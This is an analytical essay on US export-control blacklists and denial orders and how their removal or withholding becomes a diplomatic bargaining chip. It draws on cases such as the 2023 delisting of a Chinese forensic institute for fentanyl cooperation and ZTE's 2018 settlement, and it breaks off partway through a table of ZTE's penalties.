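# Delisting and Denial-Order Settlements as Diplomatic Bargaining Chips

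## What blacklists and denial orders do, and who can lift them

A government can keep its technology from a particular foreign company by blacklisting the company. Officials add it to a public list (a designation), and anyone who wants to sell to it then needs permission. Removing it from the list is a delisting. In the United States, the most important lists for technology belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the Export Administration Regulations. Those regulations cover most commercial exports of goods, software and technology, and many foreign-made products whose makers used American technology.

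BIS presents its listings as national security judgments, but some become subjects of trade negotiations. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended list restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by listed ones. The purpose, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*, was to reduce diversion, in which goods reach listed companies through unlisted firms. In November, less than two months after issuing the rule, BIS suspended it in response to trade negotiations with China. The White House announced the suspension as part of a deal, as Paul Weiss' *White House announces one year suspension of export controls affiliates rule* recounts, while BIS said it would continue evaluating the security interests involved. The division of authority over these restrictions helps explain how a security measure became a trade concession.

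### The Entity List and the denial order

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send US-controlled items without a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials can add a party if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The regulation's examples range from supporting terrorism to obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials try to find out what became of an export. Officials can list a firm that has broken no law, even for reasons outside its control, such as a host government that keeps refusing to arrange the checks.

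Formally, then, a listing is a prediction about future conduct. But Hull (2023), who was acting head of BIS in 2019 and 2020, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that listings almost always follow conduct that has already occurred. A listed firm therefore probably sees its listing as a punishment, even though nobody has proved a violation and the listing has no set end date.

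A denial order is normally a punishment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposes for violations of the export rules. BIS's *Part 764* contains the standard wording. Under BIS's *Part 766*, it can also deny export privileges to a person convicted under certain statutes, for up to ten years from the conviction, and can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order initially lasts at most 180 days, but BIS can renew it more than once.

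If a distributor in Texas wants to sell a laboratory oscilloscope to a buyer whose Entity List entry covers all controlled items, it needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. If the customer is instead under a standard denial order, a technician may not even repair an American-made server that the customer imported lawfully years ago. The repair is illegal even if no part crosses a border, because the order forbids anyone to service US-exported items that the denied firm owns. Servicing includes installation, maintenance and testing. The denied firm may not buy, sell, finance or benefit from any transaction in such items, or apply for a licence to do so. These terms make it almost impossible for a manufacturer that builds its products around American components to keep working, although BIS can authorise particular dealings on written request or issue a narrower order in the first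 place.

People also call several other American lists "the blacklist". The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals is a financial sanction. It freezes a party's assets and bars Americans from almost all business with that party and, as Hull notes, with firms in which it owns 50% or more. The Pentagon publishes a list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. This list mainly affects defence contracting and does not by itself create an export licence requirement, so the memory chipmaker CXMT could be on it but not on the Entity List. BIS's own Unverified List is milder. It covers firms whose good faith BIS could not confirm, and they lose the use of licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some items without applying for a licence.

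### Getting on the Entity List, and getting off

The End-User Review Committee decides which firms are on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury are also members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member agency can send the chair a proposal to add, change or remove an entry. The chair circulates it, and the committee votes within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait. Adding an entry takes a majority vote, which means three of the four agencies when the Treasury doesn't take part. Removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one agency can block a firm's removal.

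The asymmetry looks deliberate. The same committee also manages a list of trusted foreign buyers, called validated end-users, who can receive certain items without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a buyer to that list but only a majority to remove one. In both cases, a single agency with doubts can hold out for the stricter treatment.

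That veto can be overridden. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Neither the committee nor the board has to be unanimous to clear a removal for publication. So if Defense blocks a removal that Commerce wants, Commerce can appeal, and the case could reach the President, who also makes trade deals with Beijing.

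A listed firm can also start the process, a right the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) added to the regulations in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The firm sends the chair a written request with its reasons and supporting information. The chair passes it to all the member agencies, which vote under the same time limit, unanimity rule and escalation rights. BIS may remove a firm that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. A BIS official then sends the firm the decision, which it cannot appeal administratively. The courts offer little more recourse because, as Steinfeld points out in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, listings need no prior notice and public comment, and judges defer heavily to the government on national security.

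Both grounds for removal concern the firm's own conduct and the risk it poses, and neither mentions a concession by the firm's government. But the risk is to "national security or foreign policy interests", and the term "foreign policy interests" is broad enough to give an official some room to fit a diplomatic bargain into it. An outsider would struggle to tell from the published notice whether a removal was part of such a bargain. In November 2025, for instance, BIS removed one Chinese entity from the list, along with six aliases of another, and announced this together with the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The stated basis for the removal, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce officially suspends enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025), was the committee's review of additional information. The timing may well be a coincidence, and nothing in the notice suggests a trade.

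Firms also appeal to officials outside the formal petition process. Early in Donald Trump's first presidency, according to The Wire China, the export control lawyer Doug Jacobson appealed to senior aides of Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross on behalf of a Singaporean client that was having trouble buying American products.

### Settling a case and keeping the penalty in reserve

BIS issues a denial order through an administrative case, without a vote by an interagency committee. It opens the case with a charging letter that sets out the alleged violations. The firm has 30 days to answer and may demand a hearing before an administrative law judge. In export cases the judge's decision is a recommendation, which the under secretary who heads BIS can affirm, change or vacate.

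Many cases never get that far, because the firm settles. Section 766.18 of the regulations allows this before or after BIS serves the charging letter. Before service, BIS drafts a proposed letter and the two sides negotiate an agreement and an order. If the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement signs the order, the case ends without going before a judge. After service, the judge pauses the proceedings, usually for no more than 30 days, while the parties negotiate. The Assistant Secretary again decides whether to approve the settlement, unless the case has already reached the under secretary, who then decides. A firm has no right to a settlement offer or to the terms another firm received. A settlement also doesn't protect the firm from prosecution, because the Justice Department handles criminal cases.

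The official who signs a settlement can impose a denial order and suspend it in the same document. The firm then keeps trading on probation, subject to the order's conditions, such as payment, training and audits. If the firm breaks a condition, BIS notifies it and applies to the signing official to revoke the suspension. BIS has to show the violation but does not have to prove the original case again. The official decides how much opportunity the firm gets to respond, and may then revoke the suspension.

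BIS has used suspended denial orders against ordinary companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forwarder hit with export denial for repeated violations* describes a business that repackaged online purchases for customers abroad. In June 2021 it settled two alleged violations involving unlicensed exports of rifle scopes to China and the United Arab Emirates, and accepted a three-year suspended denial order. BIS later cut off its export privileges, apparently the agency's first denial order of this kind in more than five years. The case had no diplomatic importance. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE went through the same process, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) records the suspension, activation, new settlement and renewed suspension, all within sixteen months.

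### Where political judgment enters

The committee has 30 days to vote on a listing, but Supplement No. 5 sets no deadline for publishing the result, and a firm is not on the list until BIS publishes it. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the committee had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, and that Commerce had still not published the listings in June 2026. Between 2018 and 2024, BIS made additions every 35 days on average, as Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. Forbearance means holding back a designation that officials have judged warranted, in order to protect negotiations, and it needs no vote and leaves no public document.

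The committee can also have BIS write privately to a party, in what is called an "is informed" letter, instead of listing it publicly. BIS can also tell individual exporters that they need a licence for a given customer. This lets a government impose the restriction without the diplomatic row.

Licensing gives officials further discretion. A listing requires sellers to get a licence rather than banning sales, and each entry has its own policy for reviewing applications. When BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020, it announced a presumption of denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, as Steinfeld recounts. Changing that written policy takes a unanimous committee vote, like any other change to an entry. But where an entry calls for case-by-case review, officials can approve more or fewer licences without changing the entry, so they can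 loosen the restriction on a firm while it stays on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also suspend a whole rule. It suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS do this without first asking for public comment, so it can grant or end a suspension quickly.

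The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not make all of these choices itself. In November 2026 it released a rule on renting American AI chips remotely. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclosure for an agency press release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

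### What a listing costs an AI developer

How much a listing harms a Chinese company that trains large AI models depends on what the company was already unable to buy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence for advanced chips if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Neither restriction depends on a listing, so delisting such a company would not by itself give it access to the most advanced American chips. Delisting is therefore a smaller concession than the headlines would suggest.

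A listing adds restrictions on nearly everything else, including ordinary servers, network equipment, controlled software, and chips too modest for the China-wide rules. It restricts more if BIS attaches a footnote that extends the entry to foreign-made products. BIS listed the telecoms firm Huawei in 2019, but according to Hull, suppliers could get around the listing by moving production offshore. In 2020 BIS therefore restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American design software or manufacturing equipment, wherever the factory was. Such a footnote would probably do the most harm to an AI developer that designs its own chips and pays a foreign foundry to make them.

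A listing can take years to hurt a company. Huawei had stockpiled advanced chips and reportedly didn't run out until the end of 2022, more than three and a half years after it was listed. Hull also cites reports from 2023 that Chinese AI companies on the Entity List were renting controlled chips through intermediaries.

### China's own lists

In April 2025 China put 11 American entities on its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trade with China and from new investment there. It put 16 on an export control list, which cuts them off from Chinese dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). China's commerce ministry has suspended measures under both lists, and in November 2026 it extended the suspensions by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) and *China extends suspension of export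 controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry said it was carrying out the consensus from trade talks with Washington. It also reviews applications from companies that want to deal with the listed Americans, much as BIS does with licences. If an American negotiator offers to lift a restriction on named firms, the Chinese side can therefore offer the same in return. The current suspensions on both sides expire around 10 January 2027.

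## Four ways a blacklisting can be lifted or held back

Washington and Beijing suspended their lists together, clearly as a trade. Most removals are harder to explain. A firm may come off a list because it reformed or because its government made a concession, and the official notice can look much the same in either case.

### Earned removals, settlements, exchanges and forbearance

In an earned removal, a government lifts a measure because the firm has stopped the conduct that got it listed or no longer poses the risk. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) procedure, the End-User Review Committee must regularly review the Entity List and check whether the grounds for each listing still apply. On paper, the removal of a Chinese entity in November 2025 was earned. According to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025), it rested on commitments to improve export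 compliance as well as on the committee's review, so officials were partly relying on a promise. If officials instead find that a firm never did what they thought, they are correcting a mistake, and neither side has made a concession.

In a penalty settlement, the government lifts the measure, and in return the punished firm itself pays, reforms and accepts monitoring. ZTE's $1.4 billion settlement of 2018 is the best-known example. Settlements usually include monitoring because they don't require anyone to believe that the firm has already become trustworthy.

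In a political exchange, the government that blacklisted the firm lifts or suspends the measure in return for a concession on another matter from the firm's government, rather than from the firm. Suppose BIS lists a firm for selling to a foreign army. Delisting it because its government agreed to buy more soybeans would be a political exchange, but delisting it because its government stopped the sales would not, since stopping them deals with the reason for the listing.

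In forbearance, the government never imposes the measure, so there is nothing to lift. DeepSeek's withheld listing is the obvious example. The term applies only if officials had judged the designation warranted and waited because of the negotiations, not if a committee declined to list the firm because the evidence was thin.

### What makes a measure a bargaining chip

Strictly, a bargaining chip is a measure that a government adopts or keeps in order to trade it away, but people use the term for almost any measure that comes up in a negotiation.

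The phrase "bargaining chip" became common during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held from 1969 to 1979. The Nixon administration asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, partly by arguing that the Soviets would make concessions to stop it. A 1972 treaty limited such systems. Bresler and Gray (1977) devoted an article to the idea, *The bargaining chip and SALT*.

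In *The bargaining chip theory*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982, a former negotiator scorned the idea of weapons as bargaining chips. Supporters had called nearly every strategic weapon programme of the SALT decade a bargaining chip, but the United States then deployed them all in quantity. Cruise missiles were once called a chip, yet by 1982 the Pentagon planned to buy more than 8,500. The label helped struggling programmes get funding, and after that few people wanted to give the weapons up.

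A clearer example of an export control used as a bargaining chip came in 2025, when the United States restricted exports of ethane, a gas used to make plastics, shortly before trade talks with China in June. Washington agreed to drop the restriction almost at once. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* points out that ethane is widely available elsewhere and has little to do with military production. The article calls controls of this kind "transactional" and distinguishes them from "foundational" controls, which protect long-term security. Washington also restricted chip-design software at the same time and dropped that restriction too, but this case is less clear because a government could want to keep such software from China even if it had nothing to negotiate.

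Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes the more general practice of issue linkage, in which two governments combine dissimilar disputes into one bargain to change what each stands to gain. Elsewhere, Oye distinguishes exchange from extortion. In an exchange, a government offers not to do something it would otherwise do in its own interest. In extortion, it threatens to act against its own interest unless the other side makes a concession.

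A measure's value to the government imposing it, *V*, is the security the government gains minus the exports and goodwill it loses, leaving aside anything it could get by bargaining. If *V* is positive, the government gives up something of value by lifting the measure, and the deal is an exchange. If *V* is negative, the government would have imposed the measure only for leverage, and the deal is extortion in Oye's technical sense. The ethane restriction almost certainly had a negative *V*.

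*Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the same idea as a sequence of moves. The extorter makes a threat instead of leaving things as they are, and the victim then surrenders or resists. Surrender leaves the victim worse off than if nobody had made a threat, and carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off too. The paper's larger point is that an observer can hardly tell extortion from an ordinary trade negotiation, because that requires knowing what would have happened without any bargaining, and both sides have reasons to misdescribe it.

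The baseline for judging a delisting also moves over time. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, defines an inducement as a benefit, measured against the status quo, that one government offers another in return for a well-defined concession. A delisting fits that definition when compared with the day before it, but compared with the day before the original listing, it only gives back what the government took away. Drezner's example is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. The aid came with no such demands at first, but demands made after 1949, with the aid as leverage, would count as coercion. Similarly, officials may adopt a listing for security and then keep it, years later, only for the concessions it might bring.

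### Four tests

These questions help to classify a particular case.

A measure is a bargaining chip in the strict sense if it would not exist without the talks. The best evidence on this question is whatever officials published before negotiations began.

*Does the price relate to the conduct?* An inspection relates to a firm that officials could not inspect. A tariff cut doesn't.

*Who pays?* A firm can pay a fine or replace its managers, but only a government can resume mineral exports.

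*Who decided?* This is the weakest test, because a president can order a removal that the firm has fully earned, and a committee of officials can approve a bargain that leaders have already struck. The question is still useful because an enforcement official acting alone rarely has the authority to trade a firm's listing for something else.

| | Would the measure exist without the talks? | Does the price relate to the conduct? | Who pays? | Who usually decides? |
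|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned removal | Yes | Yes, the conduct stops | The firm | Export control officials |
| Penalty settlement | Yes | Yes, through a fine, reform and monitoring | The firm | Enforcement officials |
| Political exchange | Sometimes | No | The firm's government | Political leaders, often through the same officials |
| Forbearance | Yes, and the talks are the reason it is missing | No | The firm's government, by keeping the talks or a truce going | Whoever can delay the listing |

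### A police laboratory and fentanyl

In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put nine Chinese entities on the Entity List, including the Institute of Forensic Science, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), officials tied all nine to the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The stated grounds were unrelated to drugs. Officials described seven of the entities as "enabling" the abuses, and the institute and a textile company as "engaging in" them. One of the addresses in the institute's entry was a city police bureau in Xinjiang.

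The United States also wanted China's help with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that traffickers make largely from Chinese chemicals. After the listing, China appeared to back away from further cooperation on narcotics, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). China formally suspended that cooperation in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the listing was not its only grievance.

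American officials at first resisted a trade. The Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Admin Vows To 'Make Every Effort' To Cooperate With China* quotes Todd Robinson, a senior State Department counternarcotics official, who said in 2023 that "just un-listing it isn't going to happen". In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had made removal a precondition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) then published a letter from 16 Republican members, who accused Beijing of linking unrelated issues and using American lives as a "bargaining chip".

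On 15 November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the institute from the Entity List the next day. The docket number on BIS's *Entity List Removal* (2023) begins with 231114, which suggests that officials were already processing the rule on 14 November, before the two leaders met. BIS gave no reason in the rule, citing only "a removal proposal and review". It did not mention fentanyl or find that the institute had changed its conduct in Xinjiang. Under the committee's procedures, agencies propose removals and listed firms request them, so an American department probably started the process.

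Officials spoke more frankly outside the rule. A State Department spokesman called the listing "a barrier" to cooperation and said that removal was appropriate given the steps China was willing to take (Ching 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at Commerce, called the listing "an impediment" in testimony to Congress (South China Morning Post, *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*). His colleague Thea Rozman Kendler told the same hearing that China had made removal a condition of its help (Coalition for Prosperous America, *China’s Offer To Fight Fentanyl Market Dubious, House Foreign Affairs Chair Says*).

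This was a political exchange in which the Chinese government made a concession unrelated to Xinjiang. The committee formally approved the removal by the required unanimous vote, but the timing suggests a link to the summit. The United States had adopted the listing more than three years earlier for a separate reason, so it was not a bargaining chip in the strict sense of a measure imposed in order to be traded. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* claims that the United States historically "never treated" export controls as bargaining chips, and describes the measures of 2025 as a break with that practice. That may be right in the strict sense, but officials were already trading an existing listing in 2023.

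Yu (2023) notes in *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* that the listing also covered the address of China's National Narcotics Laboratory. Beijing could therefore argue that the listing directly hindered drug control, regardless of any negotiations. China's former ambassador had called it "shocking" that Washington would sanction the institute while complaining about fentanyl, according to Reuters' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023). Yu's article, published in the state-run Global Times, presents the removal as the United States rectifying its errors, which would mean China owed nothing in return.

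The United States got some cooperation in return. The White House reported that China had shut down some suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The White House's *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024) describes a January 2024 visit by officials from four American departments for a new working group. But Axelrod told Congress that it was too early to see measurable results. Drezner argues that such bargains are rare partly because they are hard to enforce. One side often delivers first and may be unable to tell whether the other has done its part. BIS could take the institute off the list in a day, whereas China had to police thousands of chemical sales for years. Drug deaths are also an unreliable sign of China's compliance because they rise and fall for many reasons. The United States kept one safeguard, since putting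 the institute back on the list would take only a majority vote.

The exchange also worked against the Uyghurs, who had no part in it. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, accepted that fentanyl was a grave problem but told Ching that the treatment of the Uyghurs, which Asat called genocide, was also a bipartisan concern. By delisting the institute, the United States gave up its penalty for the original conduct and received nothing on the treatment of the Uyghurs in return.

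### The Unverified List

Whether a firm stays on BIS's milder Unverified List usually depends on an end-use check, and US officials had long waited for the Chinese government to schedule these checks. In October 2022 BIS set two 60-day deadlines, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If a government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days, BIS could add the firm to the Unverified List. After another 60 days of inaction, BIS would start the process of moving the firm to the Entity List.

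China began to schedule end-use checks. In December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 25 Chinese parties off its restricted lists after successful checks, and moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had kept blocking checks on them, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). In August 2023 BIS removed 33 more parties, 27 of them Chinese. The 33 include two universities and a food control centre, according to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2023).

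These look like earned removals, because removal required the same check whose absence had caused the listing. But where Beijing had prevented the check, Beijing had to act, and the firm could do little except ask. Axelrod acknowledged this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), which credits the removals to cooperation by companies "or a host government". These cases resemble political exchange in that a government had to act, but earned removal is the better label, because removal depended on the check and Beijing conceded nothing on any other matter.

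The August removals were probably not a diplomatic concession, although officials may have chosen the date as a courtesy. The day after BIS announced them, China said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would visit within days, as The Star's *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023) notes. But the firms had passed their checks, and under the rules a deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement decides such removals on proof of good faith, with no interagency vote. BIS also added 13 Chinese parties to the list in December 2023, a month after Biden and Xi met, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023) reports. If BIS had been trading the list for goodwill, it would probably have held back those additions.

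The October 2022 policy was not a bargaining chip either, although BIS plainly meant it to change Beijing's behaviour. Exporters should be careful with a customer that nobody can inspect, so listing such a customer was useful even if Beijing never gave way.

Oye argues that governments can sustain cooperation by reciprocating, but only if each can tell when the other has cooperated. A 60-day deadline makes that easy, because both governments can check whether inspectors visited the factory in time. "Cooperation on fentanyl" has no such test, which is probably the most important practical difference between the two cases.

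### A Brazilian judge

The American sanctions on the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes are harder to classify. On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury put Moraes on its list of Specially Designated Nationals under a programme that targets serious human rights abuse, and accused him of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free speech. Moraes was overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup. On the same day President Trump ordered higher tariffs on Brazilian goods and cited the prosecution of Bolsonaro as a reason. In September a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court that included Moraes convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. On 12 December the Treasury took Moraes off the list.

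Moraes had neither changed course nor paid a penalty before the sanctions were lifted. That leaves political exchange, but it is unclear what Washington got in return. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had asked Trump to lift the sanctions while the two governments were discussing tariffs. Two days before the removal, the lower house of Brazil's Congress passed a bill that could shorten Bolsonaro's sentence, and an American official spoke approvingly of it, according to press reports at the time. But Lula's opponents had pushed the bill, so it was hardly a concession by him. Washington may have abandoned the sanctions because they had failed to stop Bolsonaro's conviction. If so, there was no bargain, and the case fits none of the four classes.

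The first test doesn't settle the question either. The sanctions came before the serious talks with Lula, but they coincided with the tariffs and put pressure on a trial in progress. Whether they were extortion in Oye's sense depends on whether the United States gained anything besides leverage from sanctioning a foreign judge. People who believed the Treasury's accusations would say it did. In any case, Brazil's division of powers made a straightforward exchange difficult, because trade concessions were up to Lula and the verdict was up to the court.

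### Two firms and one mineral

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, could each make $200 million by illegally selling American chips to a buyer under embargo. Each has a 30% chance of getting caught, and a denial order would cost each $1 billion. The expected penalty is $300 million, so neither should make the sale.

Suppose that Alder's home country refines most of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and that the United States needs it. If Alder expects its government to get the order lifted half the time, quickly and at no cost to the company, its expected penalty falls to $150 million. Alder would now expect to profit from the violation, but Birch still would not.

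If the United States punishes only Birch, Alder learns to spend more on relations with its own ministry and perhaps less on compliance lawyers. It can't be sure of rescue, because its government may prefer to use its leverage on tariffs. At the hearing on the forensic institute, Representative Cory Mills asked whether Chinese help on climate change would mean dropping Huawei from the list too. Washington had already discussed Huawei's listing in the 2019 trade talks but kept the company on the list. Birch still has every reason to obey the rules, although it may resent them, and Birch's government learns the value of controlling something the United States cannot do without.

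Prosecutors also treat like cases differently. They go easier on defendants who confess, and under the US Justice Department's guidance on charging companies, they should consider the harm to employees and others who did nothing wrong. An official who spares Alder because American factories would otherwise run out of gallium can give much the same reason. Governments go further when they free convicted spies to bring hostages home, and many people think such exchanges are justified. BIS also doesn't promise firms equal settlement terms.

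The comparison is weaker if Alder's government cut off the gallium to get the denial order lifted. In that case the government created the shortage to protect Alder, whereas nobody arranges the layoffs that follow a conviction to protect the defendant. Sparing Alder would reward the government and give it a reason to do the same again. If a flood had closed the gallium mine instead, and only Alder made pumps strong enough to drain it, letting Alder buy American parts for the pumps would be ordinary discretion, and Birch would have little to complain about.

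## ZTE in 2018: a denial order settled for $1.4 billion

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, was rescued much as Alder was. In April 2018 BIS activated a denial order that stopped the company's main operations. Chinese officials complained, President Trump intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July. But ZTE paid a great deal for its release, and it is still debatable whether the United States punished the company severely or did China a favour.

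### Selling to Iran and hiding it

ZTE's violations began with two contracts to build phone networks in Iran, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both required American components, which ZTE could not lawfully send there without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions* describes how the company packed the components with its own equipment and left them off its customs declarations. In September 2011 four senior managers signed a memo proposing that "isolation companies" supply the American parts to hide ZTE's role. Between 2010 and early 2016 ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran.

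ZTE stopped sending new American equipment after Reuters reported on the sales in March 2012, but it had resumed by November 2013. It knew that a grand jury was investigating, so it assigned about 13 employees to remove the later sales from its databases and set their email accounts to delete everything each night. It also lied to its outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed the lies on to American investigators.

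In March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List, which should have cut it off from American suppliers. But ZTE kept buying under a temporary licence that the government extended several times, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China's ZTE pleads*. The listing still seems to have worked as a threat. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty in Iran Sanctions* credits it with getting ZTE to negotiate, and the company's lawyers began to correct its false statements that April.

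ZTE settled with three departments in March 2017. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement, and accepted three years of criminal probation under an independent monitor. It also admitted 380 violations of the export rules, 96 of them for misleading investigators or destroying evidence. BIS imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement and told BIS the truth.

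### Thirty-nine employees

ZTE had assured American officials that it was punishing the people responsible, describing disciplinary action against 39 employees in letters of November 2016 and July 2017. On 2 February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for the current job, pay and bonus of every person named, and in March ZTE admitted that the letters were false. It had sent the promised reprimands only about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees concerned had received a bonus for 2016. When it activated the denial order, BIS noted that American agents had wanted to interview nearly everyone named in the July letter.

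ZTE argued that lying made no sense, because it risked a further $300 million fine, and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company", only to avoid sending some letters and docking some bonuses. It asked BIS to wait while it investigated. BIS refused, answering that ZTE had been taking illogical risks for years, including lying to investigators who were already looking into its conduct, and that its reasons did not change the fact that it had lied.

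That answer was legally sufficient, but ZTE's question is a good one for anyone interested in deterrence. Suppose sparing those employees saved the company $2 million by avoiding quarrels and resignations. A 1% chance of losing $300 million is an expected loss of $3 million, even before counting the ban. If the company had weighed costs and gains the way a single person might, it would have sent the letters.

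But managers' interests can differ from their company's. The managers who would have had to punish their colleagues probably didn't want to, and some may have been implicated themselves, while a ban would mostly hurt shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with Iran. Probably nobody at ZTE expected BIS to ask for payroll records. If this explanation is right, a heavier penalty on the company would have made little difference, but a greater chance of getting caught or a penalty on the managers personally might have.

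BIS could have collected the $300 million fine it had suspended in 2017 and left the ban suspended. It reasoned that ZTE had continued to make false statements after paying $892 million, so another fine about a third as large was unlikely to change its conduct. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the full denial order, to run until March 2025. *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018) describes the action as "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

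### Eighty-nine days without American parts

ZTE could not make its phones or network equipment without American chips and software. ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018), dated 9 May, reported that the company's major operating activities had ceased, but that it still had enough cash and was lobbying American officials to change or reverse the order.

ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* gives some idea of what the ban cost. It shows a net loss for the year of 6.98 billion yuan, about $1 billion, after a profit of 4.57 billion yuan in 2017. Revenue fell by 21%. But the largest quarterly loss, 5.4 billion yuan, came in the first quarter, which ended two weeks before the ban began. Excluding one-off items, ZTE lost only 28 million yuan in those three months, so it must have charged the $1 billion penalty it agreed to in June back to that quarter.

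The second quarter better reflects the effect of the ban itself. Revenue fell 57%, from 27.5 billion yuan to 11.9 billion, and ZTE lost 2.4 billion yuan. It returned to a small profit in the third quarter, and by the fourth its revenue had almost returned to its pre-April level. The fine therefore seems to have cost ZTE about twice as much as the quarter in which it could hardly operate. The ban also drained cash for longer than it cut profits. ZTE's operations used 5.2 billion yuan of cash in the third quarter, more than in the second.

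These costs came from a ban that lasted 89 days. ZTE could absorb them partly because BIS lifted the order while the company still had money and customers. A manufacturer in its position would have been very unlikely to survive a seven-year ban.

### Trump's intervention

When an American delegation went to Beijing for trade talks in early May, Chinese officials objected to ZTE's punishment, and by their account the Americans agreed to relay the objection to Trump. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working together to get ZTE back into business fast, that too many people in China had lost their jobs, and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. The next day he wrote that ZTE bought a large share of its parts from American companies, and that the matter also reflected the larger trade deal under negotiation and his personal relationship with Xi.

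People close to Trump described it similarly. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, told Fox News in June that Trump had done this as a personal favour to Xi. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, later wrote in a memoir that Xi had offered to owe Trump a favour in return.

None of this appears in the official documents. Richard Majauskas, the acting Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, signed all four orders: the settlement of March 2017, the ban of April 2018, the new settlement of 8 June and the order of 13 July that ended the ban.

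### How the sums fit together

News reports put ZTE's penalty at $892 million, $1 billion, $1.19 billion, $1.4 billion, $1.7 billion and $2.29 billion, and each figure is correct for a different measure of the penalty. *ZTE Agrees to Pay up to $1.19 Billion for Violating U.S. Sanctions* (2017) gives the agency breakdown for 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, which replaced its 2017 settlement with ZTE, gives the later sums.

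| Penalty | Agency and year | Amount | What became of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine and forfeiture | Justice, 2017 | $430.5 million | ZTE paid it |
| Civil penalty | Treasury, 2017 | $100.9 million | ZTE paid it |
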